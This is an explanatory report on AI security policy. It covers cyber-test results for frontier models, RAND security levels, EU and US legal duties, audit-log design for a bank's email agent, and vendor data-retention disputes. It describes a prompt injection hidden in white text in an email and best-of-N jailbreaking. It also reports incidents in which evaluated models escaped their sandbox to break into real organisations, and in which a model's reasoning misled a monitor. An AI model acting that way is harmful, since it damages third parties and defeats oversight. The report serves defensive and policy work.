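The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours in the headline and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

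GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which suggests a true success rate of at least about 78% on this network and under these conditions. At a true rate of 78%, it would have succeeded all twelve times about 5% of the time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the conditions. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated defences, but no security staff were watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, though they had no login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

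The test therefore doesn't show that the models could break in from outside, avoid an alert security team or steal weights from a developer. Results on real software and hardware are also more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the firm's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. AISI describes its own result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

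Even with these limits, $168 is well within the $1,000 budget that RAND allows an amateur attacker. RAND's 2024 scores assume that an amateur has only amateur skill, so someone who can use a model to gain more skill for a few hundred dollars belongs in a higher group. That person would still need a model without safeguards, and OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users.

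Models with downloadable weights are another source, and anyone can remove their safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that AISI found them four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap held, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. But AISI warns that its finding does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

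A yearly review of likely attackers is too slow. AISI's November tests of the Astra models came only seven months after its April report. If the bank had assessed its attackers in March 2026, it would have missed both results and would still be relying on that assessment in early 2027. It would do better to review whenever a major test result appears. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that the progress changes the risks for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that NCSC advises organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. RAND's SL3 allows seven days for critical patches on production systems, which seemed aggressive in 2024.

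### Cost, proof and relevance

Security at these levels is expensive and slows research. RAND's SL4 calls for about 100 security staff, with power to overrule product managers. Even SL3 would rule out popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work inside, because these tools read all the weights. Some researchers who work on making models safer would lose these tools. Some experts RAND consulted said weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

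RAND replies that better interfaces can remove much of the conflict by letting researchers run experiments without being able to copy the model. It doesn't claim that every model needs SL4. A developer can save the strictest measures for models whose theft would be dangerous, and weights that anyone can already download need no protection from theft. RAND adds that most leading developers may already follow the practices in the lower levels for research secrets. These replies are reasonable for SL3 but weaker for SL4 and SL5, where the experts disagreed widely about how much the measures would cost and how much they would help.

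Outsiders also can't easily check a developer's claim to have reached a level. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme, and at SL4 it tells developers to keep details of their defences secret. Some of its experts thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree about whether a developer had reached SL4. A lack of known thefts would not show which of them was right, because a skilled thief might leave no trace.

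Supporters are turning the levels into requirements an assessor could check. The SL5 standard is already written as NIST controls, and the NIST (2026) agenda for a workshop on AI data centres lists a talk on a RAND standard for SL3. Independent teams can also attack a developer's systems and publish a summary that leaves out the details.

The bank objects instead that it holds no valuable weights. RAND's list of 38 attacks leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection, so even a vendor at SL5 might not stop the white-text email. The attackers the bank faces are also less exotic. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, run with cheap open models or illegally resold access. All the weaknesses these attacks exploited were already known.

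The method is still useful to the bank, even if most of RAND's controls aren't. Limiting the mail agent to the sender's own record cut the expected loss from malicious emails to $500 a year. An intruder who takes over the bank's network could bypass the agent and falsify all 200,000 records, at a cost of $2 million. If cheap AI attacks raise the chance of that to even 1% a year, the expected loss is $20,000, or 40 times the remaining loss from malicious emails. The bank should then pay for patching and network monitoring before it buys another email filter. It can also ask its vendor which attackers the vendor's security is not designed to stop.

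## The view that security duties should be set by law

The bank can ask its vendor which attackers the vendor's security doesn't stop, but the vendor doesn't have to answer, follow NIST's drafts, hire an auditor or buy attested hardware. Legislators and regulators who favour binding rules think the lack of obligation matters most when a security failure mainly hurts people outside the company that could have prevented it.

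### Why a company might spend too little on security

Suppose that storing each customer's emails in a separate system would cost the vendor $500,000 a year and cut the annual chance of a serious breach from 2% to 1%. A breach would cost the vendor $10 million, including lost business, and its 3,000 business customers $30,000 each, or $90 million in total. Separate storage would therefore reduce expected losses by $1 million a year. Only $100,000 of that reduction would be in the vendor's own losses, so a vendor that considers only those losses won't pay for it.

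The customers could in theory cover the whole cost by paying $167 each, but they don't know one another and can't easily check whether the vendor has done the work. Even if a voluntary framework recommends the measure, the vendor still loses money by adopting it.

A legal duty changes the vendor's decision only if somebody enforces it. The vendor saves $400,000 a year by leaving the measure out. If a regulator has a 10% chance each year of noticing the omission, the fine has to exceed $4 million for compliance to be cheaper. With a 2% chance, it has to exceed $20 million. A law therefore needs an inspector, a penalty and a date from which both apply.

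### Logging and security duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its logging and security duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in employment decisions, education, law enforcement and credit, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, roughly the operator.

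*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lives. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the article lists what the logs must contain at a minimum, including the start and end of each use and who verified a match. It has no such list for credit systems, so it does not specify whether their logs must include the prompt or the model version.

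Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but an email with hidden instructions seems to fit its description of an outsider altering a system's outputs.

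It is less clear how anyone would show that a level of security is appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws on machine-learning research to examine the difficulties of putting such provisions into practice, and aims to inform the standards and benchmarks that would clarify them. Once the EU officially recognises such a standard, a system that follows it counts as meeting the requirements the standard covers.

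*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that for most stand-alone high-risk uses, including credit, the provider assesses its own system without an outside assessor. This resembles the self-attestation that the White House stopped requiring in January 2026. The main difference is that European authorities can later demand the documents and logs, and fine a provider whose system falls short.

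Providers must keep the system logs they control for at least six months, and *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers. At the mail agent's pace, six months of logs would cover about 120,000 emails. Someone who was refused a loan in January and complained in August could find that the relevant log had been deleted, unless another law required the bank to keep it longer. The Act assigns the duty to whoever controls the logs but doesn't specify who should control them. None of these articles sets a time limit for revoking access, so the bank's 15-minute limit would still be its own choice.

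Logs are useful only if somebody can find them. The privacy association IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that those policies cover a particular AI system and that someone knows how to retrieve its logs.

### Models with systemic risk

*Article 55* covers general-purpose models whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. According to *Recital 114*, this duty applies whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside another product.

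The article doesn't define "adequate" or specify which attackers developers must defend against. Until the EU publishes a suitable standard, a developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice. The code's safety chapter, under which developers list the attackers they defend against, therefore has more weight than an ordinary voluntary document. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

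The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. It can also request security measures or have the model withdrawn from the market. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, but a developer that refused the Commission could face a fine. Article 101 caps the fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

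The maximum fine is the same for breaches of the high-risk duties, except that smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts. A ten-person firm with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €60,000.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic event recording** (Article 12) | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| **Cybersecurity** (Article 15) | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
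| **Log retention** (Article 19) | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| **Log retention** (Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| **Security of the model and its infrastructure** (Article 55) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### The 2026 delay

The first four duties in the table were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed them by 16 months. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028. The main reasons legislators gave were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

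A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling more units of the same type. A credit-assessment product launched in November 2027 could therefore be sold for years without meeting Article 12 or 15. Replacing the underlying model would end the exemption if it counts as a significant design change. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

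The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. Financial services supervisors remain responsible for AI systems that banks provide in connection with those services.

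### What falls on the bank and what falls on its vendor

If the bank operates in the EU, its mail agent probably isn't a high-risk system, because changing addresses and cancelling cards are not on the Act's list. In that case, the high-risk duties would not apply to the agent even after December 2027. The developer of the underlying model would still have to meet the Article 55 duty if the model posed systemic risk.

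The bank's legal position changes if it wants AI to assess whether mortgage applicants are likely to repay. It could buy a finished product from its vendor, or give the job to the mail agent, which already reads the applicants' emails. If it used the mail agent, the bank would turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one, and the Act would treat the bank as the system's provider.

| | Mail agent as it is now | Finished credit product from the vendor | Mail agent given the credit work |
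|---|---|---|---|
| **Event recording and cybersecurity** | No high-risk duty | Vendor | Bank |
| **Log retention** | No high-risk duty | Vendor and bank, each for the logs it controls | Bank, for the logs it controls |
| **Assessment before use** | None | Vendor assesses itself | Bank assesses itself |
| **Security of a systemic-risk model** | Developer | Developer | Developer |

A bank that chose the third column would need a lot of help from the vendor. The vendor would have to supply technical documentation, disclose known failures and give the bank access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the bank with all the provider's duties and little of the information it needs to meet them.

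The Act also requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus introduced fines for failing to do so. A vendor that has forbidden the use still has little reason to sign, so the bank would be safer buying the finished product.

As a deployer, the bank would still have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent staff to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. If it had reason to think the system was dangerous, it would have to stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities. Banks already do some of this work. Under the Act, a bank meets the monitoring duty by following financial governance rules, and it can keep AI logs with its other regulatory records. EU financial law also regulates banks' contracts with technology suppliers.

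### Sections 1512 and 1513 of the US defence act

The US Congress has instead used the government's purchasing power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 1512 of the act requires the Department of Defense to write a cybersecurity and governance policy for all the AI systems it uses. The policy must address unauthorised access, data poisoning, counterfeit parts and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

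Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), became law on 18 December 2025 and covers contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The department must develop a security framework and then change its purchasing rules to require these contractors to follow it. The framework covers model weights, source code, training data and development methods, as well as insider threats.

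Congress combined two of the approaches described earlier. As far as feasible, the department must build on NIST's publications and on its existing certification scheme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It must also give priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to interest the most capable attackers. The strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems. But the department must weigh the benefits of the requirements against how much they would slow AI development.

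The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contractor rules. The section required only a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026, with a plan containing the department's own timelines. CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and was not final until autumn 2025. If the AI rules took as long, they would arrive in late 2031.

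Contractors will have good reason to take the rules seriously once they exist. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, expects the requirements to extend deep into the supply chain and to create liability under the False Claims Act. The act lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. In 2025, the Justice Department regularly settled with contractors that had accepted cybersecurity terms without doing enough to meet them.

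The bank sells nothing to the Pentagon, so section 1513 gives it no rights. It might benefit if its vendor also hosts models for the Pentagon and uses the same controls for every customer. Crowell & Moring think the rules may become a de facto standard for the wider market. But the vendor could also build a separate, better-protected service for the military and leave the bank's service unchanged.

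California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased model weights. Each developer still decides how strong its security should be, but the state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

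### The case for voluntary standards

People who prefer voluntary standards argue that legislation can't keep up with AI. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators had to add one during negotiations. NIST can revise a draft profile after a few months of comments, but even a short delay to the AI Act required a new regulation.

Legislators can reduce this problem by writing broad duties, as they did in Article 15, but somebody then has to supply the details. The EU left them to standards bodies, and when the standards were late, it postponed the duties too. This seriously weakens the case for legislation, because the law turned out to depend on the same kind of standards that its critics would have used without a law. Some duties are less affected than others. For example, a rule that companies must keep logs for six months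 is easy to check and should still make sense when the models have changed.

The critics also argue that detailed rules favour large firms. If it cost $200,000 to bring one system into compliance, a company with $2 million in revenue would spend 10% of it, while a company with $2 billion would spend 0.01%. The European Union partly concedes this in the Omnibus, which describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected". The Omnibus weakened a duty to train staff in AI, partly because of the burden on smaller companies, and gave more mid-sized firms simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

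This relief weakens deterrence. If the vendor in the earlier example were a mid-sized firm with a turnover of €80 million, it could owe at most €2.4 million for breaching the high-risk rules. With a 10% chance of detection, only a fine of more than $4 million would lead it to pay for separate storage. It would therefore still save money by breaking the rule, and its 3,000 customers would still bear most of the loss. Regulators could make up for the lower fine by inspecting such firms more often, but that would bring back some of the burden the EU wanted to remove.

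## What should be logged, and who should hold the logs

The EU's AI Act requires whoever controls a high-risk system's logs to keep them for at least six months, but it doesn't settle who should control them. Investigators want complete records going back a long way, because an attack can last weeks and nobody knows in advance which email will matter. The bank wants to keep its customers' letters away from the vendor's staff. The vendor wants to detect when someone is using its model to break into other companies, which is hard without examining what people ask the model.

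Letting either the vendor or the bank hold the only copy of the log is also risky. Suppose the mail agent falsifies a payout account the day after the vendor changed the model without notice. The vendor would benefit from a log that still showed the old version number, and if the bank had loosened the agent's permissions that morning, it would benefit from a log that showed the old permissions. Most companies wouldn't falsify a record, but a court or an insurer will want more assurance than that before trusting the log.

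### What one entry should hold

A log entry for an agent's action should let someone who wasn't there work out what happened and who allowed it. It needs at least eight fields: the time, the human principal (the person whose authority the agent acts on), the agent's identity, the model version, the tool, the target, the authorisation and the result. The bank adds a ninth, which points to the email that prompted the action. The bank's entry for one change of address might look like this.

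| Field | The bank's entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | 14 April 2026, 10:04:17 UTC | Whether the action came before or after a decision to revoke access |
| **Human principal** | Customer records manager, employee 4471 | Who answers for the action |
| **Agent identity** | mail-agent-01, on its own account | Which of several agents acted |
| **Model version** | The vendor's March release, with a hash of the build | Whether the bank had tested this version |
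| **Tool** | update_postal_address | What kind of change the agent asked for |
| **Target** | Customer record 118204, postal address | Which record to check or repair |
| **Authorisation** | Rule 7, "sender's own record only"; permission issued 10:00, expires 10:10 | Which version of the policy allowed it |
| **Result** | Succeeded; old address kept | Whether staff can reverse it |
| **Source** | Email 88213, with its hash | What the agent had read |

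The account holder who wrote the email isn't the principal. If the log listed the sender as the principal, a stranger with a forged address would appear to have authorised the change.

The bank should log refusals too. If a hidden instruction makes the agent request a new payout account and the database refuses, that refusal may be the only sign of the attack. The agent's software should write the log entry before it calls the tool and add the result afterwards. If it waits until the call ends, a crash can leave a changed record with no log entry.

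### Content and metadata

Everything in the table is metadata, which records facts about the action without the words that led to it. A content log also holds the email, the system prompt, the model's reply and the full text the agent passed to the tool.

Metadata is enough to catch some attacks. If a thief uses the agent's stolen key to send 50,000 requests at three in the morning, the time and volume of the requests reveal the theft. But in the white-text attack, the metadata would show a valid agent calling a permitted tool on a normal working day, so an investigator needs the email itself to find the hidden instruction.

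Content logs are a problem because they gather in one place every account number and complaint that customers have sent. Thirty days of the agent's work comes to about 20,000 emails. Metadata reveals less, though a record that one customer wrote to the debt desk five times in a month is still sensitive.

Different parties can hold the two kinds of log. The bank keeps the emails, and an auditor or the vendor gets the metadata with a hash of each email. In a dispute, the bank hands over the email, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the email is the original. Somebody who holds the hash of a short message, such as "please cancel my card", could guess the wording and test the guess. The bank can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each message before hashing it and keeping the number with the email.

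### Making a log tamper-evident

The simplest way to expose later edits is a hash chain. The software hashes each new entry together with the previous hash, much as a chip updates its register when it measures software. If someone changes an old entry, recomputing the chain no longer produces the latest recorded hash.

This helps only if someone has kept a copy of the original latest hash, because an administrator who can rewrite the log can also recompute every hash after the edit and leave the log consistent. The bank therefore has to send the latest hash to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as its auditor or vendor, or publish it in a public log. The hash is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the emails. If the bank sends it once a day, an administrator could rewrite up to a day's entries, covering 960 emails, before the next hash goes out. Sending it every ten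 minutes reduces that to 20 emails.

A Merkle tree makes checking a single entry in a long log faster than a chain does. The software hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2^20) takes 20 rounds. To prove that one entry is in the log, the bank supplies the entry and, for each round, the other hash in the pair. The checker combines them in order and checks that the result matches the root. The proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a chain, a checker who knew only the latest hash would need a hash for every later entry, which is about 34 MB for the oldest entry.

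At four entries per email, the bank's agent would take about 273 working days to fill that tree. The bank could use the tree to prove to one customer what happened to that customer's record without showing anyone else's. A similarly short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. Public logs of website certificates already work this way.

Neither structure shows that the software recorded every event or that its entries are true. If the agent changes an address and nothing writes an entry, the chain and the tree are both still valid, because the missing event never had a hash. To look for gaps, the bank has to compare the log with independent records from other systems. If the vendor bills for 960 requests and the agent's log shows 957, somebody should look for the other three. The bank can also compare the log with the database's own list of changes.

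### The 2026 dispute over retention

Zero data retention had been the usual arrangement for business customers with sensitive data. The vendor's filters examined each request by itself, and the vendor stored nothing afterwards. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days. Anthropic holds the data for customers who buy from it directly, and the cloud provider holds it for customers who buy through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

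Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and a filter that checks each request separately can't detect the repetition. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text. If its automated systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't edit records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it longer.

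Many customers would not accept Anthropic's data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, regulated firms would have had to tell their own customers about a new data vendor, rework contracts and meet internal rules on storing sensitive material. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called it essential for catching attacks that span several requests.

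OpenAI didn't do the same. On 19 August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the content on its own infrastructure, and OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related requests. When it finds one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can choose to share the content in an appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. In every version, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because it is legally required to report such material.

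*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the consultancy Convective's reading of OpenAI's implementation guide, describes a logging system that OpenAI began rolling out in phases on 22 September. The system stores an interaction only if a classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. It encrypts the record and writes it to the customer's storage with a 30-day expiry, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to the record. If the customer adds its own key, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

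This arrangement doesn't give the bank an audit log. If the system selected 2% of requests, the store would hold about 400 of the past month's 20,000 emails, and the email behind a falsified record would probably be missing. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research describes the system as privacy-preserving misuse detection and says OpenAI never presented it as a forensic record.

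Anthropic announced its own version on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic runs the detection, and alerts go to the customer's staff. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are options that the customer turns on separately. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

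The system reached public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that its alerts contain neither prompts nor responses and that security teams can feed them into their existing monitoring tools. For customers who buy through Amazon Bedrock or Google, the cloud provider runs the detection, and the data never leaves that provider's environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. Customers who haven't been told they are eligible remain under the 30-day rule.

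| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | In force from 9 June | Previewed 19 August | Announced 1 September |
| **Who stores the content** | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Customer | Customer, if it opts in |
| **Who holds the keys** | The provider; eligible customers can add their own | Customer, if it adds its own key | Customer, if it opts in |
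| **Who runs detection** | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic; on Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider |
| **Who reads alerts** | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | Customer; OpenAI sees category and severity | Customer |
| **Delivered by early December** | Still applies to customers without an exemption | Phased rollout since 22 September | Public beta since November, without Microsoft Foundry |

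By the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted that detection needs some record that lasts beyond a single request, and both let the customer hold it. They still differed over what the vendor learns. OpenAI gets a signal about each alert, whereas, according to Anthropic's announcement, its alerts go straight to the customer, whose people "take it from there."

That works well when the attacker is an outsider with a stolen key, because the bank wants to catch the attacker as much as Anthropic does. If the customer is the attacker, the alert goes to the people who caused it. Limiting the system to eligible customers reduces this risk, but a dishonest employee on the customer's security team would still see the alert first. OpenAI's signal offers some protection, but it contains only a category and a severity, so OpenAI might find it hard to tell an attacker from a penetration tester.

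The length of the record also matters. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long its new monitoring window is and never argued that 30 days was the right length for the old one. An attacker who waits 31 days between steps will never have two steps inside a 30-day window, but a ten-step attack at that pace would take 279 days.

Customers also take on work that the vendor used to do. If the detector wrongly flagged one email in a thousand, the bank would get about one false alarm each working day, and someone would have to read each flagged email. Wells Fargo, which helped shape Anthropic's design, has staff for this, but a regional bank may have to take people off other work.

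Both systems depend on software that can read the content while the vendor's employees can't. A contract can promise this, but the customer can't verify it. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes encryption and remote attestation as stronger evidence than a written policy. Incidents are when a vendor's engineers most want to look inside the system, and the talk lists them among the challenges, along with software updates and appeals.

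The phrase "zero data retention" also covers less than it seems to. Anthropic excludes beta products from its agreements unless it agrees otherwise with the customer. It keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them, and it may cache data for up to 24 hours when a customer asks for output in a fixed format. Willing advises buyers to ask separately about logs, metadata, telemetry and safety signals. The bank's policy should name the features its agent may use, because a developer who starts uploading attachments through the Files API could end zero retention without the legal department noticing.

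### A file that Copilot read without leaving an entry

All of these arrangements assume that the log contains the event. In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that audit logs did not always show which files Microsoft 365 Copilot had used to answer questions about a company's own documents. Normally, when an employee asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log showed that Copilot had opened it on the employee's behalf. If the employee also asked Copilot not to link to the file, Copilot still summarised it, but the log did not show that Copilot had used it.

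Korman reported the fault on 4 July, and Microsoft's fix reached customers on 17 August. Microsoft issued no CVE and told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had described the same fault a year earlier. A company that relied on its Copilot logs from that period, for instance to show which staff had opened a file before resigning, could not tell from the logs that entries might be missing.

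The weakness seems to have been that the record depended on how Copilot presented its answer. A Merkle tree would not have helped, since the entries it protected would all have been genuine. In a safer design, the component that hands over the file writes the log entry, whatever the model includes in its reply. For the same reason, the bank should have its database record the mail agent's changes rather than rely on the agent to report them.

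### Evidence that nobody had read

In 2026, Anthropic's logs held evidence of break-ins by its own models for months before anyone looked. During cybersecurity evaluations, several models had reached the open internet through a misconfiguration and broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic stored the transcripts, including the models' commands and written reasoning, but didn't monitor them as the tests ran.

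Anthropic started to look for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had carried out a break-in. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day, after examining 141,006 runs. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence of it had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

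A fourth incident, from January, took longer to find because Anthropic's first search, by an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR. The incident's transcript should have attracted attention much earlier. According to Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, it showed the model trying to abort its task, failing because of a fault in the test software, and then trying to give up seven more times. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September, more than seven months after it happened.

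Once somebody started reading the transcripts, finding the first three incidents took a day and publishing them took another six. Almost all of the delay came before the reading started. If Anthropic had deleted these transcripts after 30 days, the April evidence would have been gone by the end of May. Even with a six-month limit, the evidence of the January incident might have been deleted. These were Anthropic's own tests, so it could keep the records without holding any customer's letters. The bank can't keep everything so freely, but it can make sure somebody reads its logs well before it deletes them.

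Checking metadata might have exposed the problem sooner. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The models were supposed to have no internet access, so even one connection to an outside address was a warning sign. Anthropic accepts that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly. Investigators still needed the logged content to establish what the models had done and whether they had recognised that their targets were real.

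After the fourth discovery, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents, and Anthropic reported no others of similar severity. The company also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that read the models' written reasoning after the event would have missed one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to the same false conclusion, that the model was in a simulation. Reviewers should therefore be able to judge an agent's actions separately from its explanation of them.

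Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Evidence can also appear outside a company's logs. In early September, independent researchers reported about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Muncaster reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident.

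### What would settle the dispute

Much of the argument over retention is about how well detection works, which could be tested. An outside team could stage 100 attacks, spread each over several accounts and weeks, and mix them into ordinary traffic. The vendor would run its detector on metadata alone, and on content kept for one day, seven days, 30 days and 90 days. If the detector caught 80 attacks with seven days of content and 82 with 30, the vendor would struggle to justify the longer period. If it caught 40 with seven days and 80 with 30, customers who object to storage would have to explain why missing the additional 40 was acceptable. The results should include false alarms, since customers now have to deal with them.

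Another test would check whether the log is complete. The bank could have its agent perform 299 planted actions, then look for each one in the log. If all 299 appear, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the log misses fewer than 1% of actions of that kind. But the Copilot fault appeared only with certain wording, so a tester who always phrased requests the same way could easily have missed it. Some of the planted actions should also come from people trying to avoid the log.

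The bank and the vendor should also test the custody arrangement. Without warning the other side, a bank administrator should delete a log entry, and someone at the vendor should try to open a stored email. If the auditor's copy of the latest hash exposes the deletion, and the vendor's attempt fails and leaves a record, both sides have some reason to trust the arrangement. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement mentions lodging hashes of the customer-held records with anyone else. Doing so would require few resources and make it much harder for a customer to alter its own records after an alert.

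Until somebody publishes such results, the bank would probably do best to keep the content, send hashes and limited metadata to the vendor, and give its auditor the latest hash every ten minutes. This doesn't resolve the case where the vendor suspects the bank itself. The vendor will then have an alert and a hash but no emails, and will need either the bank's cooperation or a legal right to see them.

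## Whether access can be revoked in practice, and how to test it

An alert is useful only if the bank can then cut off the account behind it. Under the bank's policy, the mail agent must lose all access within 15 minutes of a decision to revoke it, and administrators have a written procedure to follow. An auditor can find both documents, and people who work with frameworks often count this as a control. Many incident responders say that nobody knows whether access can be revoked until someone has revoked it and tried the old credentials.

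The documents have some value because they specify who may switch off an agent at night without calling a director. NIST's assessment step also includes checking whether a control produces the desired result, so a careful assessor would time a revocation. But an assessor who only reads the procedure and a few closed tickets could miss a delay like the bank's original 45 minutes.

NIST, NSA and CISA mostly side with the responders. Their October practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They call for fast ways to block or terminate an agent, drills, and tests of control measures before deployment. They also advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. A forgotten key in a shared folder could therefore let an agent, as well as a thief, regain access.

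### What the bank has to withdraw

Disabling the mail agent's account ends only part of its access.

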